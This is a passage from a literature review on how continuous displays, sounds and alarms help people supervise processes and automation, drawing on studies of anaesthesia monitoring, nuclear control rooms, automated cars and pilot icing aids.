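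The evidence for reducing the number of alarms is less consistent. In one experiment with seven two-person crews, filtering out about half of the alarms made little difference. The crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of later ones, with or without the filter. In a later Japanese experiment with nine crews of three, ranking alarms by priority did not help crews identify the first fault, but it helped them find a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. Alarms seem least effective when the crew is already dealing with another problem, and a continuous display would require the same attention.

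### Drawing the physical limits of the process

Ecological interface design is an approach to deciding what a continuous display should show. Sanderson (2006) explains it in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, drawing on the work of the engineer Kim Vicente. The designer first analyses the system's purpose, the functions that serve it, the physical parts that carry out those functions, and how all of these depend on one another. The display then shows these relationships and the limits within which the system can work, with the current values set against them.

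The leaking tank, where the controller hid the leak by opening the inlet valve, shows what this adds. If the tank does not leak, conservation of mass requires that

inflow − outflow = rate of change of the tank's contents

Suppose 12 litres a minute flow in, 10 flow out through the normal outlet, and the level is steady. Then 2 litres a minute must be leaving by some other route. A page with the three correct numbers gives the same information, but the operator has to think to subtract. An ecological display might show inflow and outflow as two bars with a line joining their ends. The line would slope whenever the flows differed, so an operator who saw a sloping line next to a steady level could detect the leak long before the valve reached its limit.

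Sanderson reviews mixed results from anaesthesia. Many of the displays follow the spirit of the approach without the full analysis. One, by Zhang and colleagues, showed eight vital signs as three-dimensional shapes with markers for the normal range. Anaesthetists responded faster with it in two of four test scenarios and had better situation awareness in one, which Sanderson calls a weak result. Another display plotted the heart's pressure against its volume. Its users took longer to bring the patient back to normal but were more likely to succeed.

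Predictive displays did somewhat better. One by Syroid and colleagues showed each drug's predicted concentration in the patient's body over time. Anaesthetists using it reached the intended concentrations faster, kept closer to them and reported less workload than those with a conventional display. With a similar display for an anaesthetic gas, users made changes sooner, but the concentration overshot just as often and was no more stable.

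The approach also requires more measurements than an ordinary display, and they have to be accurate. A faulty flow meter that reads 12 instead of 10 would produce the same sloping line as a leak. Sanderson cites experiments in which people struggled to tell a failed sensor from a failed system when the display derived many of its values from few sensors. The problem is worse in medicine than in a process plant, because many of the body's higher-level functions are hard to measure directly and nobody has a complete model of them.

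### Six patients at a glance

Anaesthetists usually look at a monitor for only one or two seconds at a time, so a display that takes longer to read may be of little use. A group in Zurich developed an avatar, an animated drawing of the patient, to make vital signs quicker to read. Its skin turns purple when the patient's oxygen is low, its lungs move with the patient's breathing, and heat waves or ice crystals appear when body temperature is abnormal.

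Garot, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, tested an avatar-based display with 38 anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses. The screen showed six simulated patients, two of them critically ill. It then went dark, and participants had to recall whether 11 vital signs for each of the two critically ill patients had been too high, normal or too low.

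Sixteen participants saw each screen for ten seconds. They recalled a median of 11 vital signs with the avatar and 7 with ordinary numbers and curves, and their median workload rating was 10 points lower with the avatar (67 rather than 77 out of 100). The other 22 participants had thirty seconds. They recalled a median of 16 vital signs with the avatar and 15 with numbers and curves, and their workload ratings did not differ. The avatar apparently helps people read a screen faster, but gives them little that they couldn't get from the numbers with more time.

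The test favoured the avatar in several ways. Participants answered in the same three categories that the avatar uses, and in the avatar condition they could also see the conventional display. They watched the recordings without interruption, whereas real central monitors are usually in busy places. The avatar's developers ran the study, and Philips was turning the concept into a product. The test also measured how well participants recalled a patient's state, which is a different task from noticing that it has begun to change.

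The avatar's three categories limit its value for early detection. In *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review by the same group, Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020) point out that the avatar cannot show trends, which can reveal slow changes before a vital sign becomes too high or too low. They recommend it as a supplement to ordinary monitoring. The avatar is always on the screen, but it changes only when a value crosses a limit, so it gives no earlier warning than an alarm with the same limit. It also makes no sound.

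### Displays in the line of sight

Pilots and anaesthetists often have to look away from their instruments. One solution is to put the display in their line of sight. A head-up display places flight data over a pilot's view through the windscreen, and a head-mounted display shows an anaesthetist patient data on a small transparent screen in front of one eye.

In one study that Sanderson reviews, anaesthetists in a full-scale patient simulator detected ten critical events faster with a head-mounted display than with an ordinary monitor. In another, anaesthetists wearing one spent more time looking towards the patient, but the researchers could not tell whether they were looking at the patient or at the display.

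A display that is always in view can improve awareness of the values it shows but make people more likely to miss other events. Sanderson cites a review by Christopher Wickens of laboratory and flight-simulator experiments in which pilots using a head-up display to monitor their flight missed unexpected events in the outside world, or noticed them late, even though the events were in plain view behind the display. The anaesthesia studies had tested only tasks that the participants expected, for which this problem is unlikely to arise. When Sanderson's own laboratory tested unexpected events, people wearing a head-mounted display were slightly more likely to miss them.

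### Listening instead of looking

Sound can also inform people continuously, without their having to look at a display. Since the 1980s, operating theatres have used pulse oximeters that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and beep with every heartbeat. The rate of the beeps gives the heart rate, and their pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. Unlike an alarm, the sound continues while all is well, so the anaesthetist can listen for a change while doing something else. The anaesthetist can also notice if the beeping stops, so the sound helps show that the monitor is working.

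Sanderson, Watson and Russell (2005), in *Advanced patient monitoring displays*, call this kind of support "continuous informing". In an experiment described in Sanderson's later review, anaesthetists detected a fall in oxygen significantly faster when the pitch varied than when every beep had the same pitch. Both conditions had the background sound, so the improvement came from the information in the pitch. The sound is imprecise, however, and in another study anaesthetists consistently overestimated the oxygen level and underestimated how much it had changed.

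To extend the idea to breathing, Watson and Sanderson (2004) combined the oximeter's tone with a sound that conveyed the rate and depth of the patient's breathing and the carbon dioxide in each breath. With sound alone, anaesthetists judged the patient's condition as accurately as with a visual display, and they did better at a second task performed at the same time. In an earlier experiment by Seagull and colleagues, sound also left people freer to do another task, but they detected problems faster with the visual display.

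An operator can look away from a screen, but everybody in the room hears a sound. One tone may be tolerable for hours, but ten at once would probably be impossible to follow and would annoy everybody else. Sanderson and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested how the new sounds would fit into an already noisy operating theatre.

Signals felt on the skin don't disturb other people. In one experiment that Sanderson cites, people identified heart-rate alarms more reliably from a vibrating wristband than from sounds. But the wristband gave alarms rather than continuous status, and touch can convey fewer values at once than sound or vision, so it seems better suited to getting someone's attention than to keeping them informed.

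### One drift in four forms

The forms differ in how they show the slow drift discussed earlier, in which a value rises from 50 by one point a minute and an alarm sounds at 80. After ten minutes, a number on a page reads 60, which is informative only to an operator who remembers the 50 or knows what the value should be. A picture with three categories still looks normal, and will for another twenty minutes. A graph shows a steadily climbing line. A tone has risen in pitch, but by so little from one beep to the next that a listener may not notice.

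All four displays are on all the time, but only the graph makes it easy to detect the drift early. A page of raw numbers is therefore a weak test of continuous display, and the 10% that NOVA's operators achieved with one is little evidence of what a better display can do. Likewise, good results with graphs do not justify filling a screen with numbers. If the value jumped from 50 to 80 in ten seconds, the graph would lose most of its advantage, and the tone would be the best of the four because nobody would have to be looking. No experiment described here compared all four on the same fault, so this ranking is an inference from separate studies with different people and tasks.

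### Alarms that show how sure they are

Designers can also improve alarms by making them more informative. In a 1989 experiment that Brookhaven reviews, 12 pilots on simulated fighter missions performed better with complete warning messages than with abbreviated ones. Adding a picture of the switch they had to press did not improve their performance further.

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence for a fault is. A three-state alarm uses two thresholds, so that weaker evidence produces a "warning" and stronger evidence an "alarm". Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) tested both types on 60 university students in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*. The students kept the level, flow and temperature of water in a simple simulated process within limits, while a second screen gave alarms for two possible faults.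 They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it, but had to acknowledge it to see the readings they needed to decide whether the fault was real.

Half of the two-state alarms were real. In the three-state system, 90% of "alarms" and 10% of "warnings" were real. The researchers scored students on how well they distinguished real signals from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When deciding whether to respond to the first fault's alarm, students scored 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two. The low score was almost inevitable because real and false two-state alarms looked identical. The diagnosis that followed is a fairer comparison, and students scored 0.97 with three states and 0.92 with two. For the second fault, whose readings could mislead if the first fault had also occurred, the diagnosis scores were 0.76 and 0.66.

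Each fault was present in 20 of 40 rounds, so these percentages mean 20 alarms, 18 of them real, and 20 warnings, 2 of them real. A student who answered every alarm and ignored every warning would avoid 18 wasted checks but miss 2 faults. The students tended to ignore the warnings, so in one combination of alarm types they often did not check whether the first fault had occurred, which made the second fault harder to judge.

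It is uncertain how well this would work in a real plant. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not operators and that their simulator was simple. The simulated faults were also far more common than real ones. In a plant where few alarms are genuine, a signal that is right one time in ten might be among the best available, and operators who had learned to ignore it would miss many real faults.

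### Muting alarms that the operator expects

An operator who has been watching a value climb towards its limit learns nothing new when the alarm sounds. The alarm is a nuisance to that operator, although it would have been useful to somebody looking elsewhere. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) tested a system meant to distinguish the two cases by tracking the operator's eyes.

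Twenty-four engineering students watched several graphs and tried to predict which value would set off an alarm, while keeping the water level in a simulated tank within limits on another screen. An ordinary alarm highlighted the graph in yellow and sounded a chime. The system instead showed a silent yellow outline if the student had looked at the graph at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and the value's behaviour had made an alarm foreseeable. The researchers tried three separate criteria for foreseeability: the value was close to its limit, fluctuating strongly, or heading for the limit on a projected curve.

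The students preferred the three versions, taken together, to ordinary alarms, but none significantly improved their control of the tank. Herdt and colleagues suggest that controlling the tank took up so much of the students' attention that the alarms made little difference. The task also had no other sounds to compete with the chime. Professional operators, who mostly monitor rather than control by hand, might benefit more, but the experiment did not include any.

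Students often failed to predict the alarm even when the system muted it, which raises a safety concern. Their eye movements did contain some information about what they expected, since the odds that a student had correctly predicted the alarm were almost four times as high when the system muted it as when it did not. But strongly fluctuating values led to the most muting without the best predictions, perhaps because people look repeatedly at a value when they are unsure how it is changing. Herdt and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on the number of looks, beyond which the system would treat the operator as confused and sound the alarm as usual. Even that would not protect the operator who most needs the sound, one who looks at a value twice, expects it to be normal and misreads it.

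## Experiments with people supervising automation that can fail

In most of the simulator experiments so far, the process went wrong while the equipment monitoring it kept working. The automation itself can also fail, sometimes without raising an alarm, and the supervisor then has to notice the failure unaided. Researchers have studied this in simulations of cockpits, air traffic control and cars.

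### Complacency

The manual of NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead people to stop watching because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured its effect on 40 people who flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were missing far more of its failures than the others were.

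*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the task in more detail, as performed by 24 adults. Four gauges with moving pointers were always visible. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer off the center of its scale. If the automated routine detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the routine corrected the fault within four seconds. If not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its high-reliability setting and nine at its low-reliability setting.

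People supervising an automated routine whose reliability varied were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose routine had constant reliability did much worse, and whether that reliability was high or low made no significant difference. Everyone had a continuous display of the true values, so the display alone was not enough to keep people from missing malfunctions.

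Participants could read the gauges well enough to detect failures very efficiently when Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh made monitoring their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Detection was worse when they also had other work, as most real supervisors do. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks but also warned them that the routine was imperfect.

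Some neglect of the gauges was therefore reasonable. To be sure to catch a fault that lasts ten seconds, a person must look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times a block. A person who did so would catch two malfunctions that the automation missed with the better routine and seven with the poorer one. If people had weighed the effort of looking against the benefit, those with the poorer routine should have looked more often and caught a larger share. They did not, which suggests that people judge automation by its consistency as well as its error rate. But probably only six people had each steady routine, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Later research did find that people monitored much worse at realistic levels of reliability, and that their monitoring declined as they gained experience with the system.

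Complacency can also stay hidden while the automation works. Suppose the routine catches 14 of 16 malfunctions and the person catches one of the other two. Together they catch 15. If the routine stops and the person still catches only half, the person catches eight of 16. Parasuraman and colleagues simulated such a failure by switching the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with a steady routine improved but did not reach the level of those whose routine had varied.

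According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers understand fairly well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, for example by occasionally returning control to the operator. This remedy changes the operator's job without changing the display.

### Controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give airlines more freedom over their routes, which would have left air traffic controllers with more monitoring and less directing. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) tested the likely effect on experienced controllers. In half of the simulated scenarios, the controllers directed traffic as usual. In the other half, they watched it on the radar screen without giving instructions or talking to pilots. Traffic was either moderate or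 heavy.

The researchers asked controllers questions about the traffic and timed the answers, treating slower answers as a sign of lower situation awareness. When controllers were directing traffic, its volume did not affect their awareness. When they were only monitoring, their awareness was lower, and it dropped sharply in heavy traffic. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions afterwards. Yet they reported no loss of awareness and found monitoring less work.

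A later simulation with 18 air traffic controllers measured how well they detected aircraft on course to come too close to each other, which is a more direct measure of safety. Passive monitoring and heavy traffic both made detection worse, and the researchers recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft.

The radar screen showed the traffic continuously in both roles, so these results support Bainbridge's argument that live values replace only part of what people learn by controlling a process. They don't show that alarms alone would have been better, because neither experiment made that comparison. They do cast doubt on the common practice of evaluating displays by asking operators whether they feel well informed, because the controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment would have said yes.

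### A confidence bar in a car

Many automated cars steer and control their speed but need the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. They usually signal this with a takeover request, an alarm that tells the driver to take control. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) tested whether drivers do better if the car also displays its confidence level.

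Sixty drivers aged 25 to 40 each drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator at the University of Iowa. Once they reached 65 miles an hour, they switched on the automation and answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. The researchers promised a $15 bonus for a good score, which gave the drivers a reason to look away from the road. Eight times during the drive, the automation lost track of the lane markings and the car began to drift onto the shoulder. Six of these failures came with a takeover request, and two came without one.

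The drivers were randomly assigned to three groups, which had different displays between the speedometer and the rev counter:

| | Request only | Confidence bar | Bar and chime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation working | Green road symbol | Green road symbol and full green bar | Same as bar group |
| Five seconds before a request | No change | Bar shrinks and turns yellow; a lane line disappears from the symbol | Same, with a chime |
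| Takeover request | Red steering wheel and a sound | Same, with the bar red and at its minimum | Same as bar group |
| Silent failure | No change | No change | No change |

After a request, both groups with a bar looked up from the tablet sooner than the request-only group. The group with the chime took over fastest, and its lead over each other group was statistically significant. Gaspar and colleagues say that the bar-only group also took over faster than the request-only group, but they report no separate test of that difference. The request-only group seemed to turn the steering wheel soonest, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that these drivers grabbed the wheel instinctively because they were less prepared.

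Drivers took over before the request in only 25 of 360 opportunities. Even if all 25 came from the two groups with a bar, those drivers acted on the early signal only about one time in ten, assuming the groups were equal in size.

The silent failures were much harder to catch, and only one of the 60 drivers caught both in time. If the driver did nothing, the simulator jerked the car back into its lane, and in 63 of the 120 silent failures the driver looked up only after the jerk. Afterwards, drivers rated how likely they would have been to take control without an alert. Their average rating was near the middle of the scale, which was far too high given how rarely they caught the silent failures.

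The request-only group reported more comfort and trust in the automation. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the other groups' lower trust may have been more accurate, since the system was imperfect. But drivers with a bar saw it drop ten times, and a failure followed only six of those drops, a positive predictive value of 60%. The request-only group had no equivalent false alarms. The four false alarms could explain the lower trust without any effect of continuous information.

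Drivers with a bar got an earlier warning as well as a different display, because the bar changed five seconds before the takeover request. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 145 metres in that time. A request that sounded five seconds sooner might have helped as much as the bar did. The bar-only and chime groups saw identical bars, so the chime group's faster takeovers are evidence for adding a sound, which is itself an alert. To isolate the bar's contribution, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that heard the chime but had no bar.

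The bar was also not very continuous. It had three levels and stayed full until the car was close to failing, so it could not show a gradual decline in how well the car detected the lane. It worked like the three-state alarm that Ragsdale and colleagues tested, which had an "all is well" light that stayed on.

A second part of the experiment shows why taking over is a better measure of success than looking up. The tablet went blank for 0.3 seconds before half of the requests, to free the driver's attention. Drivers then looked up sooner but took over more slowly, and some looked confused on the video. When the tablet stayed on, some drivers finished their trivia question before responding.

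The US Department of Transportation and a research centre of Aisin, a car-parts maker, funded the study. The results don't obviously favour a product, but the most encouraging one, the earlier glances, is also the least direct measure of safety.

### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

A confidence bar shows the driver a level of confidence but not the reasons for it. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, argues that people rely on automation at the wrong times because they cannot follow how its behaviour interacts with a changing situation. A display that continuously shows what the automation is doing and how close it is to its limits should let them see a failure coming.

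Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead, is a good test because drivers can't easily see how hard it is working. Suppose, for illustration, that it can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes at 1 and then 2 metres per second squared, the system matches it and the gap looks much the same. Drivers can't see the problem from the steady gap, just as operators couldn't see it from the steady level in the leaking tank. A display of braking effort would show 33% and then 67%. A warning set at the limit would sound only at 100%, when the system had no braking left.

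Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested cruise control displays with 48 drivers in a fixed simulator. Their first experiment compared cruise control that gave separate warnings with cruise control that continuously showed how close it was to its limits. Drivers with the continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before it failed. A second experiment compared a visual display, a sound display and a combination of the two, and the combination performed best. Their 2007 simulator study also found that a continuous visual display improved drivers' situation awareness.

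This is the best direct evidence in driving for continuous display, because the display gave drivers information that a single late warning could not. Seppelt and Lee conclude that designers should inform drivers about the automation's behaviour instead of only alerting them to failures. But their results don't justify dropping the alerts. Cruise control approaches many of its limits gradually, but if the car ahead suddenly braked at 6 metres per second squared, the example display would jump from 0% to 100% with no useful time in between. Seppelt and Lee also say the benefit depends on designers considering how much looking and thinking the display requires.

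### Warnings with and without a status icon

A status display may add little if a car already gives good warnings. In *Supporting the changing driver's task*, van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016) tested this with 37 drivers and a simulated system that drives in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. Every driver used three designs. The first gave only sounds, a gentle one when the driver needed to pay attention and a harsh one when the driver needed to take over. The second added an icon behind the steering wheel that showed the system's state. The third replaced the icon with lights around the steering wheel and windscreen that pointed towards a hazard, and it also vibrated the seat when the driver had to take over.

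In the scenarios where only the driver could prevent a collision, drivers had accidents in 7 of 48 trials with sounds alone, 6 of 47 with the icon and 10 of 49 with the lights. These differences could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real difference as small as the one between sounds alone and the icon would take more than 5,000 trials of each design, so the experiment cannot show that the icon is useless, though it makes a large benefit less likely.

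In another scenario, which posed no immediate danger, the car being followed left the lane and the system could not continue without it. Drivers took over successfully in 39% of trials with sounds alone and 56% with the icon, but those who took over were slightly faster with sounds alone (4.3 seconds compared with 4.9). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the icon helped people understand what the car needed but took time to read.

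The clearest effect came from the signal's position. When two stretches of motorway merged, both visual designs silently signalled an approaching vehicle. Drivers noticed the signal in 83% of trials with lights at the side of the windscreen and in 41% with an icon behind the steering wheel. Both signals appeared only for the event, so this result compares two silent alerts. It agrees with the SEEV model of attention.

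More than half of the drivers preferred the lights, the design with the most accidents, although 17 of the 37 found them excessive. Most ranked sounds alone last, whereas the Iowa drivers who got only a takeover request were the most comfortable. The 37 drivers could compare all three designs, while each Iowa driver used only one.

A simple alarm can also be enough if it comes early. Van den Beukel and colleagues cite an experiment by Gold and others in which a takeover request with five to seven seconds' warning let drivers avoid a stationary object even if they had not been watching the road. The five-second head start that Iowa's confidence bar gave is therefore a serious alternative explanation for its benefits.

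### Aids that tell pilots how sure they are

The case for displaying confidence is stronger when a person has to decide whether to believe advice. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft hard to control, and the right response depends on where the ice is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave pilots an automatic aid for detecting and handling icing. Pilots usually learn only how reliable such an aid is overall, but some in this experiment also saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence in its own performance. The graph improved trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in the aid matches the trust it deserves.

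Suppose an aid gives correct advice 70% of the time, and a pilot deciding alone is right 60% of the time. A pilot who knows only these averages should always follow the aid, and will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in half of the cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and low confidence in the other half, where it is right 45% of the time. A pilot who follows the aid only when its confidence is high, and otherwise decides alone, will be right in 95% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 77.5% overall.

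The gain disappears if the displayed confidence doesn't track the aid's accuracy. If the aid is right 70% of the time whatever confidence it displays, a pilot who rejects its advice in half of the cases because the display shows low confidence will be right only 65% of the time, which is worse than always following the aid.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested how an aid that is sometimes wrong affects pilots. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each, in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display with a description of the icing, and the third had a command display with instructions for responding to it. Accurate information improved performance with either display. Pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than those with no aid, especially if the information came as a command or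 the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues therefore recommend status displays over command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads a description still has to choose a response, and so has a chance to notice that the description doesn't match the conditions.

### What happens when continuous support stops

People can also come to depend on continuous support. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment on steering forces, not displays, so it applies here only by analogy. Thirty-two drivers steered a simulated car with a motor attached to the wheel. In some trials, the motor continuously nudged the car towards the middle of the lane. In others, it acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the middle, much as an alarm would. Both kinds of support prevented large errors, and continuous support kept the car closer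 to the middle.

The researchers then switched the motor off without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been using strong continuous guidance strayed up to 0.68 metres from the middle on average, compared with 0.46 metres for drivers who had steered unaided throughout the trial. On a matching curve with the guidance working, the figures had been 0.27 and 0.44 metres. Threshold guidance had no such after-effect. The after-effect was brief, and the researchers judged it less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance.

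A display doesn't steer, so there is no reason to expect an after-effect of the same size when one goes blank. Whether drivers noticed the failure is more relevant to displays. Continuous guidance kept a force on the wheel, which also showed that the system was working, and most drivers noticed when that force disappeared. Most did not notice when threshold guidance stopped, and could not have, because it had been acting only about 3% of the time.

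### Faults that the automation does not detect

A heartbeat can show that a system has stopped, but not that a system running normally is wrong. In the Iowa experiment's silent failures, the confidence bar stayed full and green while the car left its lane. In the complacency experiment, the "OK" light stayed on while a pointer was in the wrong place.

An uncertainty display shows what the automation calculates from its own sensor readings. If a fault leaves those readings looking normal, or if the software misinterprets them with full confidence, the display will look the same as it would without the fault. Checking it more often or making it larger cannot help. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), which evaluates displays for drivers who are busy with another task, defines uncertainty as the automation's "reliability or confidence" in handling the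 current situation. These can differ, because reliability is how often the automation is right and confidence is its own estimate of that. In a silent failure, confidence is high although reliability has dropped sharply.

Suppose a car's automation fails on ten of every 1,000 stretches of road, and its confidence bar drops for nine of these failures and never drops by mistake. The bar then stays full on 991 stretches, one of which contains a failure. A driver who sees a full bar is right to feel safer, since the risk has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. But the driver can detect the remaining failure only by watching the road, and the full bar is a good reason to stop watching. Improving the automation's self-check reduces the number of failures the bar misses, but it also strengthens that reason.

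It is uncertain whether a full bar makes people worse at catching silent failures. Gaspar and colleagues do not compare the three groups on this point, and because nearly everyone missed the failures, the groups could not have differed much.

The supervisor needs a source of information that the fault does not affect. In a plant, this can be a second sensor of a different type, or a flow reading to check against the level. In a car, it is the view through the windscreen. An independent source can feed either a continuous display or an alarm that sounds when the two readings disagree, so using one does not settle the choice between displays and alarms. The gauges in the complacency experiment were independent of the "OK" light, but people with other work to do still missed much of what the gauges showed.

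The automation's own output can help if it shows what the system has detected and lets the driver judge whether that is right. If a car marks every road user it has recognised, a driver who sees an unmarked cyclist can tell that the car has missed one, which a confidence figure would not reveal. *From awareness to intent* (2026) tested a similar design for silent failures. Forty-eight people drove a simulator with a head-up display that overlaid on the road either what the system perceived or what it planned to do. Such displays improved takeovers by improving drivers' situation awareness. Showing what the system perceived raised awareness most, while showing its plans did more to match drivers' trust to its abilities.

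This experiment used a new design rather than repeating the Iowa study, and it does not settle how drivers absorbed in another task would perform. The method also depends on the supervisor being able to compare what the system displays with what is actually there. A driver who cannot see a cyclist because of darkness or a parked van cannot notice that the cyclist is unmarked, and an operator in a windowless control room needs a second sensor to make the comparison.

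## Observation of control rooms and hospital wards

Researchers have sat in control rooms and operating theatres to see which alarms operators act on, how they adapt their equipment and how they work out which changes on the screen matter. Experiments don't show how operators do this last task on an ordinary shift, because the researchers decide in advance which changes matter.

### Monitoring against a noisy background

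Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, watched operators during normal running at two nuclear plants with different control rooms. Monitoring was difficult because too much was happening, and operators had to pick out the findings that mattered from a noisy background and then follow them up. Laboratory research on vigilance, such as Mackworth's clock experiments, suggests instead that the hard part is noticing a small abnormality while nothing else is happening.

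For *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008) spent about 24 hours with five groups of operators at a Brazilian nuclear plant during a planned shutdown and start-up. When technicians began testing instruments just after the shutdown, nuisance alarms filled the control room, mainly because the alarm system did not adjust for whether the reactor was running, starting up or shut down. The crew could stop the sound only by opening an equipment cabinet and switching it off there, which was against the rules, but the supervisor suggested doing it anyway. Some equipment also stopped during the tests, and the reactor operator said the crew could not tell whether the tests or a real problem had caused it. Carvalho and colleagues chose these periods because the workload was at its highest, so an average day is probably quieter.

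Mumaw and colleagues found that operators responded to the noise by making important information stand out more, reducing meaningless changes, creating information the control room did not provide, and using the equipment to save themselves mental work. In the tank example, an operator might mark the level bar where a transfer should end, to check the level at a glance, or move the limit of an alarm that keeps switching on and off.

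The researchers describe monitoring as active problem-solving, guided by what the operator knows about the plant. But Honeywell's *Best Practices for Information Presentation*, which draws on site surveys by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, describes a mostly passive console operator who monitors the display and intervenes only when required. Both descriptions can be true, since an operator may touch no control for hours and still be deciding what to check next. They suggest different screens, though, because an operator who is following up a hunch needs more than the alarm that is enough for one who is only waiting.

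Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, repeated the fieldwork in a newer, computer-based control room, observing eleven operators for about 88 hours. These operators used many of the same strategies but usually carried them out differently. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a paper on the same fieldwork, suggests that operators in computer-based rooms need to know more about the interface, as distinct from the plant. Operators have to make the fixed layout of an old hard-wired panel more flexible, whereas a computer offers far more possible arrangements, which they have to narrow down to what suits the moment.

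Calling up pages and arranging windows takes work. Lewis and Persensky, in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call these "interface management tasks" and warn that they can become excessive in some circumstances and might affect safety. Reading a value that is always displayed in the same place requires none of this work. An experiment will not measure that advantage if the researchers open the right page for participants.

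Power-grid control rooms combine a fixed display with a flexible one. *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) describes a map board whose coloured lights show grid operators the state of the network and any alarms. The board has few or no numbers, and operators look up the measurements on separate computer screens.

### A leak with a display but no alarm

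During the start-up that Carvalho and colleagues observed, a field operator walking around the plant noticed an auxiliary tank leaking and telephoned the control room. The reactor was at about a third of full power and could have shut down automatically if the tank's level had fallen far enough. The control room had no alarm for that level. A paper chart on an auxiliary panel showed it continuously, but the crew seems to have looked at the chart only after the call, to see how fast the level was falling.

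The designers had not provided an alarm for this fault, and the chart was too far from the operators' normal view to make up for the missing alarm. In practice the chart was closer to an on-demand display, useful once somebody had a reason to look. The person who found the leak noticed it while doing something else, which is the third of Stanton's three ways. Carvalho and colleagues do not report how long the tank had been leaking, so the crew might still have caught it on the chart in time. The incident is a reason to consider where a display will be as well as whether to provide one.

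### Alerts that operators set for themselves

An operator can also create information by setting a temporary alarm. Guerlain and Bullemer wrote in 1996 about process operators who set their own alerts, and a patent application that Guerlain filed for Honeywell at the end of that year describes a tool for doing so. The operator selects an icon on a diagram of the process, and a form opens with the relevant details already filled in. The operator then chooses which value to monitor, when to monitor it, what limit triggers the alert, and what kind of alert to receive.

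Suppose an operator is filling the tank on purpose, from 50%, and wants to close the valve at 80%. Watching the bar for half an hour would waste attention, and the permanent alarm at 90% would come too late. A temporary alert at 80% avoids both problems. It will also nearly always be correct, because the operator has set it for an event that is almost certain to happen. But if the pump stops halfway, the level never reaches 80% and no alert sounds. To catch this, the operator would need a second alert that sounds if the level is still below 80% after 35 minutes, or would have to look at the bar.

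An alert like this signals that a job has reached a certain stage, not that something is wrong. Anaesthetists use a similar signal. Sanchez Svensson (2007), in *Monitoring practice and alarm technology in anaesthesiology*, observed operations in which the anaesthetist had to keep the patient's blood pressure low and steady to limit bleeding. The machine measured the pressure every one to three minutes and sounded a single tone with each new reading, whatever its value. A bar on the screen showed how long remained until the next reading.

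In one episode, a seated anaesthetist glanced at the bar, saw that a reading was due and sat up. When the tone sounded, she turned to the monitor, checked the pressure and turned away. Sanchez Svensson saw this repeatedly, and found that anaesthetists also took the tone as a cue to check all the other readings. They often used the same moment to examine the patient, adjust the anaesthetic and write up the paper record.

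The tone determines how often the anaesthetist looks at the display, whereas in the lead-time calculation the operator chose this interval. It also indicates that the monitor is still working, since an anaesthetist who expects a reading may notice if none comes. It works because the anaesthetist has one patient and one reading to wait for. A plant operator with a hundred values could not have a tone for each, but one regular prompt to scan the overview might have a similar effect.

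In another episode, an anaesthetist needed information that neither a display nor an alarm provided. While a surgeon was cutting into a patient's scalp, the blood pressure rose from 79/46 to 116/64. A second anaesthetist came in, stared at the monitor and asked his colleague what was going on. She said she thought it was pain, she had already given a drug and they would have to wait. He could see the values and could have read the written record, but he had not seen the incision or the treatment that explained them. Someone who takes over supervision partway through needs that history, which a screen of current values does not show.

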